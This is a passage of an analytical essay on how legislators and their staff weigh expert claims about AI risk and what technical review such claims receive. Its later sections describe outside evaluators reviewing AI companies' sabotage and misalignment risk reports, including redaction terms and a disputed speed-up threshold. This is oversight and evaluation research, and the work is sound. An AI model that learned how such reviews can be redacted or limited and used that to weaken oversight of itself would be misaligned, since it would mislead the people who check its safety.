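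Prior attitudes affect how politicians read evidence when the subject is politically charged. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave 954 Danish politicians figures on how satisfied people were with two providers of a service. Reading the figures correctly took only simple arithmetic. When the politicians knew that one provider was public and the other private, their views on privatisation affected which one they thought the figures favoured. Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to weaken this bias, but it made the bias stronger.

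Politicians can interpret an exposed error in an argument about AI to fit their existing views in the same way. Someone who already opposes regulation can treat one wrong figure as proof that the whole case is unsound, while a supporter can dismiss it as a typing mistake. Surveys after Climategate showed a similar split between conservatives and liberals. If the Danish result carries over, sending both politicians a longer and more thorough correction would not bring their views closer. But that result concerned satisfaction figures rather than a named expert's mistake, and a politician may find an invented reference harder to explain away than an unwelcome percentage.

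### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared policymakers' responses to an AI risk argument with and without an exposed error. The experiments on admitting errors tested members of the public or scientists, and the experiments on legislators gave them information that nobody had discredited. Combining the two designs would not be difficult in principle.

Suppose every participating legislator reads the same one-page warning about AI and hacking, by an adviser they have not heard of. Chance divides them into three groups:

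- **No error.** The page says that the attackers' software often made several requests a second. A neutral note from another researcher follows, so that all groups read about the same amount.
- **Error.** The page says thousands of requests a second, and the other researcher's note points out that this is wrong.
- **Error with correction.** The page and the note are the same as in the error group, but the adviser also admits the mistake and gives the right figure.

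Anthropic made and corrected this mistake in 2025, and its main conclusion did not depend on the figure. A legislator who became much less worried about AI and hacking after reading the note would therefore be overreacting. The researchers would have to tell everyone the correct figure at the end, since it would be wrong to leave lawmakers with a false one.

The questions afterwards should measure belief in the claim, trust in the speaker and concern about the danger separately. Participants would give the probability that AI carried out most of the attack. They could rate the speaker on the scale from *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015), which has separate scores for expertise, integrity and benevolence. They would also say how urgent AI-enabled hacking is compared with other problems. Actions would be more convincing than ratings,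 so the researchers could also offer a meeting with the adviser or with a different expert on the same danger. If fewer legislators in the error group wanted to meet the other expert, that would be spillover.

This design could distinguish between the three expectations about errors. Spillover would lower the error group's ratings of both the speaker and the concern. If interests determine the ratings, only opponents of regulation will rate the speaker lower, so the researchers would need to ask about attitudes to regulation some weeks earlier. If correction works, the correction group should rate the speaker higher than the error group does, and perhaps higher than the no-error group does.

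A matching version with a dismissal would test whether legislators punish the two kinds of mistake equally. It would also help to add a group in which the adviser reports the error before anyone else finds it, as METR did and Hancock did not. In research on consumers, bad news hurt companies less when they revealed it themselves than when an outsider did, but only if they already had a poor reputation.

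The main obstacle is finding enough legislators. Each group would need about 230 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, the gain in perceived ability that Ebersole and colleagues measured. Three groups would require about 700 legislators, or nearly one in ten US state legislative offices, and the version with a dismissal would require twice as many. Spillover is likely to be weaker than the effect on the speaker. If it were half as large, three groups would require about 2,800 legislators, so finding no spillover in a smaller experiment would be only weak evidence that there is none.

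Even with a large sample, ratings taken five minutes after participants read a correction are weak evidence of which advisers an office will call months later. The researchers could get better evidence by having the adviser write to every participant again after three months to offer a briefing on a new subject, then counting the replies.

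## How legislative staff sift expert claims

In the US Congress, an aide usually hears a technical claim before the legislator does and decides whether to pass it on. Researchers have interviewed these legislative staff, who gather information, advise and draft for members and committees, and have counted what committees cite and whom they invite to testify. This research shows whom staff trust and what they check, which allows a reasonable guess at which errors about AI they would miss. None of it followed a source before and after an exposed mistake.

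### Who brings the claim

A former aide estimated that about 90% of the material congressional offices receive is unsolicited, according to the Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*. The 2019 Harvard report drew on more than 140 people in and around Congress.

Many people who visit legislative offices describe their issue as an emergency. Sheril Kirshenbaum, a scientist and former Senate aide, interviewed 26 current and former senior staff in 2022, 15 from Democratic offices and 11 from Republican ones. *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making* (Kirshenbaum, 2024) quotes one who said that people came in all day with a crisis and that "95% of the time they're not telling the truth". This is one person's offhand figure, and the same aide added that the rhetoric could be "well-intentioned", so the complaint was more about exaggeration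 than lying. The result still resembles a cry-wolf effect, because staff who have heard exaggerated claims about fisheries or drug prices may doubt an accurate warning about AI, even though it comes from different people.

Some organisations try to get to know staff before asking them for anything. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, runs a fellowship for congressional staff and says it keeps Cato's scholars "top of mind" for the people who run Congress from day to day. Cato partly credits the fellowship for the 30 testimonies it delivered to Congress in 2024. One of its scholars submitted testimony for a hearing on AI and antitrust.

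In Britain, parliamentarians often hear a claim before their staff do. García Martínez gave most of her ControlAI briefings directly to parliamentarians, so any checking by staff came afterwards. Members who want a second opinion can ask the House of Commons Library or the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which writes short briefings on research for both Houses.

### Whom the aide asks

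Kirshenbaum asked where staff would look for information on climate change, genetically modified organisms and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The subject made little difference to their answers. She then ranked ten sources by how often and how favourably people mentioned them. Party leaders came first, followed by committee staff, the internet, constituents, colleagues, government bodies such as the Congressional Research Service, industry lobbyists, academic scientists, think tanks and, last, non-governmental organisations.

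Kirshenbaum later described this research in *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), which reports 30 interviews. Nobody she interviewed would call a scientist first. According to the essay, staff put lobbyists, party leaders and committee staff ahead of universities as sources. The earlier ranking shows a smaller gap between lobbyists and academics, with lobbyists seventh and academics eighth, both well behind the internet.

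Kirshenbaum's method may exaggerate how much personal connections matter. She found participants through her contacts and then through theirs, and many said they would not have spoken to any other researcher. People who agree to an interview because they know the interviewer probably value personal connections more than most. But a 2018 study of water policy staff, which Kirshenbaum summarises, also found that a trusted network had the most influence on how they receive information.

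Staff with less than three years' experience were the most likely to use the internet and government bodies. The longest-serving staff relied on colleagues, committee staff and lobbyists. One Democrat with 12 years in Congress would ask senior colleagues "does this sound right?" and called this "so much of the job".

Committee staff have particular influence over technical claims. The Belfer Center found that aides in members' personal offices use committee staff to evaluate information, asking them detailed questions about it and its political merits. Committee staff also introduce aides to outside experts and draft much of the legislation. One committee aide's opinion of a claim, including any mistake in that opinion, can therefore reach many offices.

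Asking several people is a good way to check a doubtful claim if they judge it independently. Taken literally, the aide's 95% means that only 5% of crises are real. If each colleague says "that sounds right" about 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, one such answer raises the chance that the crisis is real from 5% to about 19%, and the same answer from a second colleague raises it to about 52%. But if both colleagues got their opinion from the same committee aide, the chance stays at about 19% after the second answer.

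Lobbyists offer political information as well as facts. One Democrat told Kirshenbaum that a good lobbyist will say honestly what an industry thinks and "what kind of deal they can accept". A Republican called lobbyists to get information quickly and in an understandable form, along with its effects on particular members' constituents. Others saw a danger in relying on lobbyists. One said that "lobbyists can run circles around you" if you lack the experience to judge for yourself, and that people then stop trusting your office's assessments.

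### What the aide checks

The most detailed study of how staff use science comes from K. L. Akerlof of George Mason University and her colleagues. Between 2017 and 2019, they interviewed 42 congressional staff and surveyed 68 scientists and engineers working in Congress on year-long fellowships. *Comparing Scientists’ and Non-Scientists’ Use of Science in Congress* (Azma, 2024) reports that both groups judged credibility in similar ways. They looked for bias, expertise, and the type and quality of a source's publications, and they seldom found a source helpful if they thought it was biased.

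All of these mainly check the source. That takes much less time than checking the claim, but it cannot reveal a mistake by a reputable expert. Jeff Hancock would probably have passed a check of his expertise despite his two invented references.

Time is scarcest when an office has not yet made up its mind. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary of the study for animal advocates, gives the share of staff who reported each obstacle:

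| Obstacle | Office already has a position | Office is still forming one |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | 67% | 94% |
| Biased sources | 71% | 76% |
| Complexity of the science | 67% | 76% |

Checking is therefore hardest when the answer could most easily change what the office does.

Staff disagree about whether they can correct for a source's bias. Some told the Belfer Center that a biased source is fine as long as the aide knows about the bias, and most agreed that senior, expert staff correct for it better. But one former aide thought many colleagues could not do it, particularly on subjects such as biotechnology and social media, which do not split neatly along party lines.

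From a source's bias, an aide can infer the likely direction of an error but not its size. Suppose an aide saw the claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, noticed that a security company had funded the work, and halved the figure to be cautious. There would be no more evidence for 40% than there was for 80%.

### Fellows and support agencies

An aide with technical training can question the claim itself. J. C. Cannon, a former Microsoft programme manager, worked for the House Ways and Means Committee in 2016 on a fellowship from TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress. An industry lobbyist complained to him that it would be very hard to add identification numbers to medical devices so that hospitals could trace faulty ones. Cannon asked which data formats and interfaces the industry was using and said the job sounded like "a day of work". By his account, which the Belfer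 Center repeats, the lobbyist became flustered and soon left.

The representative dismissed a safety measure as impractical. Most aides could not have answered him because they would not have known which questions to ask. But Cannon is the only witness, and nobody tested his estimate either. Even if changing a database takes only a day, getting every manufacturer and hospital to use the new numbers might take years.

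Few offices have someone like Cannon. In 2019 TechCongress was placing about ten fellows a year, and the average fellow received offers from eight offices. Congress has 535 voting members, so most offices had to rely on experts who worked for someone else.

Legislative staff can turn to a support agency, a nonpartisan body that advises a legislature. Staff told the Belfer Center that the Congressional Research Service summarises a subject quickly and explains well what Congress has tried before. Many also said its analysts are mostly generalists, so its reports on science can lack detail. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, opened a science and technology division in 2019 with about 70 people. Some staff doubted it could complete more than two or three substantial projects for Congress a year.

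From 1972 to 1995 Congress had an agency for assessing expert claims, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). At its height it employed about 200 people, and it published about 750 studies. The Belfer Center credits the OTA's 1982 report on synthetic fuels with leading Congress to cut more than $60 billion from a proposed $86 billion programme to make fuel from coal. Oil prices were also falling, so the report may not have been the only cause. A new Republican majority abolished the OTA as part of a drive to shrink government.

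Senior staff seem to want better nonpartisan expertise than they have. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had.

### What reaches the legislator

Even a claim that survives these checks may not influence a decision. Akerlof's team distinguished substantive use of research, to form a position, from strategic use, to support a position already taken. Faunalytics reports that staff used science strategically 73% of the time and substantively 19% of the time. Azma reports the split from Akerlof's talk as 70% and 30%.

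*Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, by Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, reports that scientists working as fellows in congressional offices used research strategically 68% of the time and substantively 18%, nearly the same as other staff. The researchers had expected the scientists to make more substantive use of it. The fellows did find research easier to obtain and understand, but 58% of them said that other considerations outweighed it. Putting an expert in the office may therefore prevent mistakes without changing many decisions.

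The study covered only staff who worked on energy, natural resources and science, where the parties have fought for decades. Akerlof suggests in *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress* (Issues in Science and Technology) that staff have more room to use expert evidence to inform decisions on newer, less polarised subjects. If so, errors about AI could have done most harm in its early years as a political issue, when many offices had not yet taken a position.

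Staff sometimes pass on claims they know to be wrong. A Democratic aide told Kirshenbaum about defending party talking points that "weren't accurate" and looking for experts to support them. A Republican complained of having to rewrite the national party's talking points with a little local colour. Better checking would not have helped in these cases, because the aide had already noticed the problem or had no freedom to act on it.

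Legislators also pass claims to each other. Kirshenbaum describes a 1985 model in which staff inform the members who specialise in a subject, and those members inform everyone else. A member who does not specialise in AI may therefore hear a claim third-hand, probably without its reference or qualifications.

Most of this evidence comes from staff describing their own work, which they may make sound more careful than it is. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University tried to measure how staff use research more systematically with the Legislative Use of Research Survey, which they gave to 80 congressional staff. Penn State's *New survey measures the role of science in U.S. Congress* (2021) lists the survey's five scales, which cover how much staff use research, how much they value it, their contact with researchers, and where they get information in general and research in particular. The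 68 questions make offices easier to compare, but the answers are still self-reports, and none of the scales measures whether staff notice errors.

### What committees cite and whom they invite

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific research as those from Republican-controlled committees. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited research 196 more times on average in the next two-year Congress, so differences between the committees each party controls don't fully explain the gap.

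The parties also cite different research. Of the papers cited at least twice in committee documents, 31% were cited by both parties, compared with about 59% if party had made no difference. The gap remained when comparing documents with nearly identical titles. For example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank each wrote about the minimum wage, and of the 62 papers they cited between them, they had one in common.

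This pattern fits what staff say about looking for evidence to support a position, although a citation does not show why somebody included it. Many of the citations come from witnesses' written statements, so they partly reflect whom the committee invited. The pattern would tend to limit the damage from an error, because if a paper that one party relies on turns out to be wrong, the other party probably never relied on it.

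Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including staff, officials, lobbyists and journalists. Among them, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. The gap is large, but the Republican figure contradicts the Democratic aide who told Kirshenbaum that Republicans "automatically distrusted" anything from universities. Republican professionals also trusted scientists more than Republican voters did.

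Mclaren, in *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, summarises a study by Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You of 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,450 witnesses. Committees were more likely to invite researchers and government officials when they had no bill to consider. Once they had one, they turned to groups the bill would affect and witnesses who could describe its political consequences. An expert's mistake could therefore do more harm before a bill exists, while people are still deciding what it should contain.

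The same study found that committees that had relied heavily on the OTA invited fewer research experts after it closed. The agency had apparently helped them find experts as well as writing reports.

### AI in the state legislatures

The best survey of legislators' own views on AI advice is in Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. The offices that answered probably cared more about AI than the 98% that didn't, and all answered before ChatGPT existed.

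The survey's respondents ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, a large difference. Democrats on average put academics and think tanks second, and Republicans put them third, but both parties ranked them second on the ethical and social effects of AI. This is a better result for researchers than Kirshenbaum's, but the list left out party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists.

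Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four state laws on AI passed. In 2021 Colorado considered a bill on insurers' use of AI. Insurance and business groups opposed it, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported a Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition. Only two witnesses opposed it, and the bill won more Republican votes. The academics may have helped, but the second bill covered public bodies and had far fewer business opponents.

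Idaho's legislators acted on a technical dispute without resolving it. A 2019 bill on software that estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial initially required proof that the software was free of bias. Supporters said the software could discriminate by race, while an opponent who represented defence lawyers called that a "theoretical potential problem". The bill's sponsor replied that nobody outside could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. The legislature then dropped the requirement for proof and voted unanimously to open the software's documents to public inspection.

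Jeff Clayton, one of the bill's main advocates, ran a trade association for companies that insure bail payments. Those companies stood to lose business if courts used the software to release more people without bail. Clayton's interest was obvious, but his point about hidden calculations was still reasonable, and an aide who rejected every biased source would have missed it.

### Which errors would get through

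No study has tested which errors staff catch, so the answers in this table are inferences from how they describe their work.

| Error | What a busy office would probably do | Would this find the error? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT "decided" to teach itself chemistry | Ask a colleague whether it sounds right | Yes, if the colleague knows how companies train AI models |
| A professor cites two articles that do not exist | Look at the professor's job and publications | No, unless somebody tries to open the articles |
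| AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks | Notice the university's name, and perhaps who paid | It might raise doubts, but it would not reveal the faulty total |
| A study of AI and biological weapons has no control group | Read the summary, or ask a committee aide | Only if that aide has scientific training |
| METR's calculation penalises steep curves | Nothing | No |
| A bill makes developers "guarantee" that their models are safe | Read the bill, or ask the staff who drafted it | Yes |

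Staff should be best at catching errors about legislation, because reading bills is their job. Even these errors can persist when they support someone's position, as the misreadings of California's SB 1047 did.

Staff probably treat warnings and dismissals of AI risk differently, but may not always favor the same one. Acting on a warning usually requires a legislator to do something new, so an aide who has heard too many warnings of crisis will be suspicious of it. An aide who relies on an industry lobbyist for other things may be more receptive when that lobbyist dismisses a risk. But an aide who checks for bias should be quicker to doubt an investor or a company than a professor with no financial stake.

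An error would probably damage a source's credibility most when the legislator has repeated it in public. Staff told Akerlof's team that they often use science in speeches, hearings and press releases, where opponents and journalists can find the mistake. An aide who spots it in a draft can delete the sentence and may even think well of a source who helps correct it, but once the legislator has given the speech, the aide has to explain the mistake to an angry employer.

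A source's access also depends on how easily the office can replace it. Another professor can explain how AI models work, but only a company's lobbyist can say what that company would accept. An aide therefore has much more reason to keep calling a lobbyist who has made a mistake than a professor who has made the same one. This may help explain why policymakers kept listening to Andreessen Horowitz after its false claim about AI's black box, although its money explains this equally well.

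The memory of an error can disappear when staff leave. In Kirshenbaum's *Left out of the Room Where it Happens*, several staff blamed low pay for high turnover and a loss of institutional memory. If an office loses a third of its aides each year, an aide who remembers a mistake has about a 30% chance of still being there after three years. A reputation for accuracy can be lost in the same way, so careful researchers have to keep earning it with new staff.

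### Congress in September 2026

Congress's attempts to regulate AI in 2026 show that many other factors affect what happens to a warning. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a House bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

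By September, bipartisan Senate talks were the most likely route to a law that year. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from these talks that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators could not agree on how far the bill should go.

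*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that legislators did not agree on the need for regulation, although the heads of the AI companies had just appeared to. OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, played down his own role and spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies.

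The talks had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own plan. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights its proposal for federal testing of AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says the plan's six principles are meant to address "catastrophic risks" as well as other harms.

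These arguments were about who should control AI companies and how strictly. Correcting every wrong figure would not have settled whether federal law should override California's. Earlier mistakes in AI warnings had not kept catastrophic risk off the agenda, but by then legislators had seen AI companies report serious incidents of their own, which may have mattered more to them than how accurate outside experts had been. Past errors may also have made some senators less willing to trust safety groups in the negotiations.

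## What technical review public writing on AI risk receives

Technical review is a check of a text's facts and methods, before or after publication, by people able to find its errors. Writing on AI risk may get months of review or none, depending largely on where it appears. An aide who checks only the source of a claim is assuming that someone competent has already checked the claim itself.

### What each kind of text goes through

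Individual journals, institutes and publishers differ, but these are the usual arrangements.

| Text | Who checks it before publication | Can readers see the reviews? | How a correction appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Usually two or three anonymous specialists | Rarely | A formal correction or retraction notice |
| Paper at a large AI conference | Usually three or more anonymous specialists | At some conferences | Often just a new version online |
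| Preprint | Moderators, who check its subject and form but not its results | There are none | A new version beside the old one |
| Think-tank report | Colleagues, sometimes outside specialists | Rarely | A note on the web page, or a changed file |
| Company risk report | Company staff, sometimes an outside evaluator | Sometimes | A new version |
| Trade book | An editor, and a fact-checker if the author hires one | No | A changed line in a later printing |
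| Forum post | Nobody | Readers' comments are public | An edit or a comment |
| Evidence to a UK parliamentary committee | Nobody, as a rule | There are none | A corrected transcript |

Journals have the strictest review routine, but their reviewers mostly judge whether a method suits the question and seldom redo the calculations. This is how Fetterman and Sassenberg's paper on failed replications could be published with one of its results overstated tenfold. A journal's name can also lead readers to assume more review than a paper received. Reinhart and Rogoff's paper on public debt appeared in the *American Economic Review*, but in the yearly conference issue, whose papers skip the journal's normal refereeing.

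The main protection a preprint offers is its version history. MIT Sloan replaced its ransomware paper with a notice, whereas a preprint server would have kept the first version alongside any later one, so anyone could see what had changed.

Forum posts get reviewed only after publication, and only if enough readers take an interest. Readers of the pseudonymous post that checked GovAI's references on biological weapons found an unsupported citation in the post itself. A post with no comments may have no errors, or people may not have read it. LessWrong, a forum with many posts on AI risk, tries to make up for this with an annual review in which users reassess the previous year's posts, but a legislator may already have heard a post's claims by then. Books reach far more people than forum posts do, yet the mistake about water in Karen Hao's book went uncorrected for about half a year.

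### Printing the reviewers' numbers

GovAI's 2023 paper relied heavily on one classroom exercise, but GovAI later published one of the most openly reviewed texts in the field, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). The report estimates how much more likely a lone attacker would be to cause an epidemic if AI could coach people in laboratory work and planning. GovAI's policy is to send its reports through double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Righetti also had six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at prediction) make their own estimates, and he printed them beside his.

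| Estimate | Righetti | Median reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic without the AI coach | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly chance with it | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year without it | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths a year with it | 14,000 | 8,000 |

Righetti says the reviewers' estimates mostly matched his but were somewhat lower on some results. The difference matters for one of his conclusions. He values his 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, which he says would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 additional deaths, worth about $50 billion at the same rate, so on their figures the scenario falls below the threshold. An official who saw only Righetti's estimate would think the scenario clearly met it.

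Review left the estimate imprecise. The top of Righetti's range for the riskier scenario is almost 90 times the bottom, and data on such attacks are too sparse for any reviewer to have narrowed it much. Eleven people is also a small group, and any who saw his numbers before giving their own may have drifted towards them. Blind review is also hard to keep blind in such a small field. One of the two blind reviewers Righetti thanks by name, Jassi Pannu, is also on his list of people who helped him through discussions and interviews. But readers can see all of this, which is not true of most think-tank reports.

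Righetti also said in advance what evidence would show that AI had reached the level he was worried about. One condition is a randomised trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The early warnings lacked this kind of controlled experiment.

### Panels that governments appoint

The *International AI Safety Report* relies on a large and varied group of experts. The 2025 edition, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, had 96 contributors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The panel commented on drafts, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. Governments have more control over the UN climate panel's summaries, which they approve line by line. Giving the writers full discretion makes it harder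 for governments to soften unwelcome findings, but easier for them to ignore those findings later, since they never agreed to the wording.

Delay was a problem even for the large team behind the International AI Safety Report, which stopped adding new research on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out at the end of January, OpenAI announced much better test results from its new model o3, and Bengio added a note about them at the front. The team has since issued shorter updates between editions.

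The United Nations has also set up a scientific panel on AI, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Within days, a security specialist attacked the report in a blog post, *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*. The post's most useful charge is that a box on dangerous cyber capabilities bases its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model on three references: two of Anthropic's own pages and a blog post by Mozilla, which was taking part in Anthropic's project. If so, the box has the same weakness as GovAI's old references, because several citations lead back to one interested party. The post also says that the panel itself had warned, twenty pages earlier, that assurance about AI depends too much on developers' goodwill.

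The blogger's second charge goes too far. The panel repeated the claim that Mythos had found flaws that were "previously unknown" and had survived decades of human review. The blogger calls the best-known example "disproven" because a security firm, AISLE, later got smaller, freely available models to find the same flaw. But finding a flaw after someone has announced it does not show that anyone knew of it before. AISLE's result is evidence against the idea that only the most advanced models can do such work, though how strong depends on how much help those models had in knowing where to look. If the panel did not mention the result, as the blogger says, it should have.

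The other complaints are about distribution. The blogger says the executive summary came out in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss it. A delegate who reads only Arabic or Chinese would then get the conclusions without the 386 references or the passages on gaps in the evidence. The blogger has a grievance, having warned about such risks for years without being cited by the panel, which is a reason to spend a few minutes checking the three references before repeating the charge.

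### Reviewing a company's own risk report

Some AI companies now publish risk reports arguing that their models are safe enough to use. The company writes the argument, owns most of the evidence and profits if readers accept the conclusion. Anthropic has let METR review several of its reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts so that METR could judge whether the redactions would mislead the public. METR admitted that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and that a determined company could have manipulated the review.

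In May 2026, reviewers at METR found a technical error in Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" (METR, 2026).

That mistake was probably the survey's least serious problem. If a company asks ten randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a researcher, and all ten say no, as many as 26% of all employees could still think it possible, at the usual 95% confidence. If one of the ten never answered, the limit rises to 28%, so the miscount matters much less than the small sample. METR also criticised the small sample, the survey's framing and its coarse questions. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because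 of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR's handling of this error is a useful example because it gave different verdicts on the mistake, the quality of the argument and the truth of the conclusion. METR also published two reviews. The first covered the report as METR first received it, and the second, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended that people read the original. METR (2026) had done the same that March with a report on sabotage, reviewing the versions of 11 February and 3 March and listing the differences between its two reviews in an appendix. In ordinary peer review, readers see only the corrected text and never learn what was wrong with the first version.

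Outside review does not catch everything. In its next report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its automated safeguards had had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic therefore changed its earlier rating for some chemical and biological risks to a less reassuring one.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

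The same 186-page report led to METR's most important disagreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress sped up by AI. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

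The confidential version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the confidential figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

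Anthropic's public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it sounded like a measurement. METR's later estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. Calling this a technical error would be harsh, but Anthropic did claim more than its evidence showed, and the claim was a reassuring one.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued that Anthropic had crossed it. The company had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met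 the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It was already moving towards that position before the review, which may have hastened the change or made no difference.

### What reviewers may see and publish

METR's terms with Anthropic changed a good deal within ten weeks.

| Published in 2026 | What METR had to go on | What Anthropic could do to the text |
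|---|---|---|
| 1 September, tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of its own testing | Edit it, with METR approving the result |
| 20 October, review of the report's section on misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Redact it or veto publication |
| 5 November, assessment of how fast research was speeding up | The private report and a large amount of other confidential data | Redact confidential information |

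At the top of its summary, METR (2026) disclosed the September terms and stated that Anthropic was not paying for the work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that no conclusion had changed. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

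The heavier redaction of the November review does not show that Anthropic interfered with it or that the October review was more independent. The October reviewers had seen only the company's report, so their review contained less that Anthropic would want to hide. The November team saw far more and disagreed with the company about more. METR also had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Still, readers had to take much more on trust than they did earlier in the year, when METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) said that, except where noted, none of the four participating companies had removed anything important to its conclusions.

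Anthropic and OpenAI have both since made such access more permanent. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of its employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Having four groups lowers the chance that one group's blind spot goes unnoticed, but agreeing the scope beforehand gives OpenAI a say in which questions they ask.

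### How far expert judgement can be trusted

A reviewer who reports that a cited source doesn't exist is almost certainly right, but reviewers are much less reliable when they judge the quality of research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this in *TASTE*, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals in which experts had labelled one as better. They estimated that human judges would agree with the experts' labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

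If the 77% figure is right, a single reviewer would disagree with the label on almost one pair in four. Asking more people helps if they judge independently, since the majority of three such reviewers would agree with the label about 87% of the time. But if all three trained in the same group and share its assumptions, the second and third may add nothing. The labels are also experts' opinions, so even perfect agreement with them would not prove that a proposal was good.

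Test results give little support for using AI models as a source of cheap reviews. The best model in *TASTE* agreed with the labels 60% of the time, but the test used only 92 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. These results don't show that models are bad at finding false references or wrong sums, which is a different and easier task.

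The result should make policymakers cautious about what a reviewer's approval means. If three experts have checked the arithmetic, that is strong evidence that it is right, but their finding the argument convincing is weaker evidence that the argument is sound. Nor does a critic's finding it unconvincing show that it contains an error.

### How legislatures handle evidence

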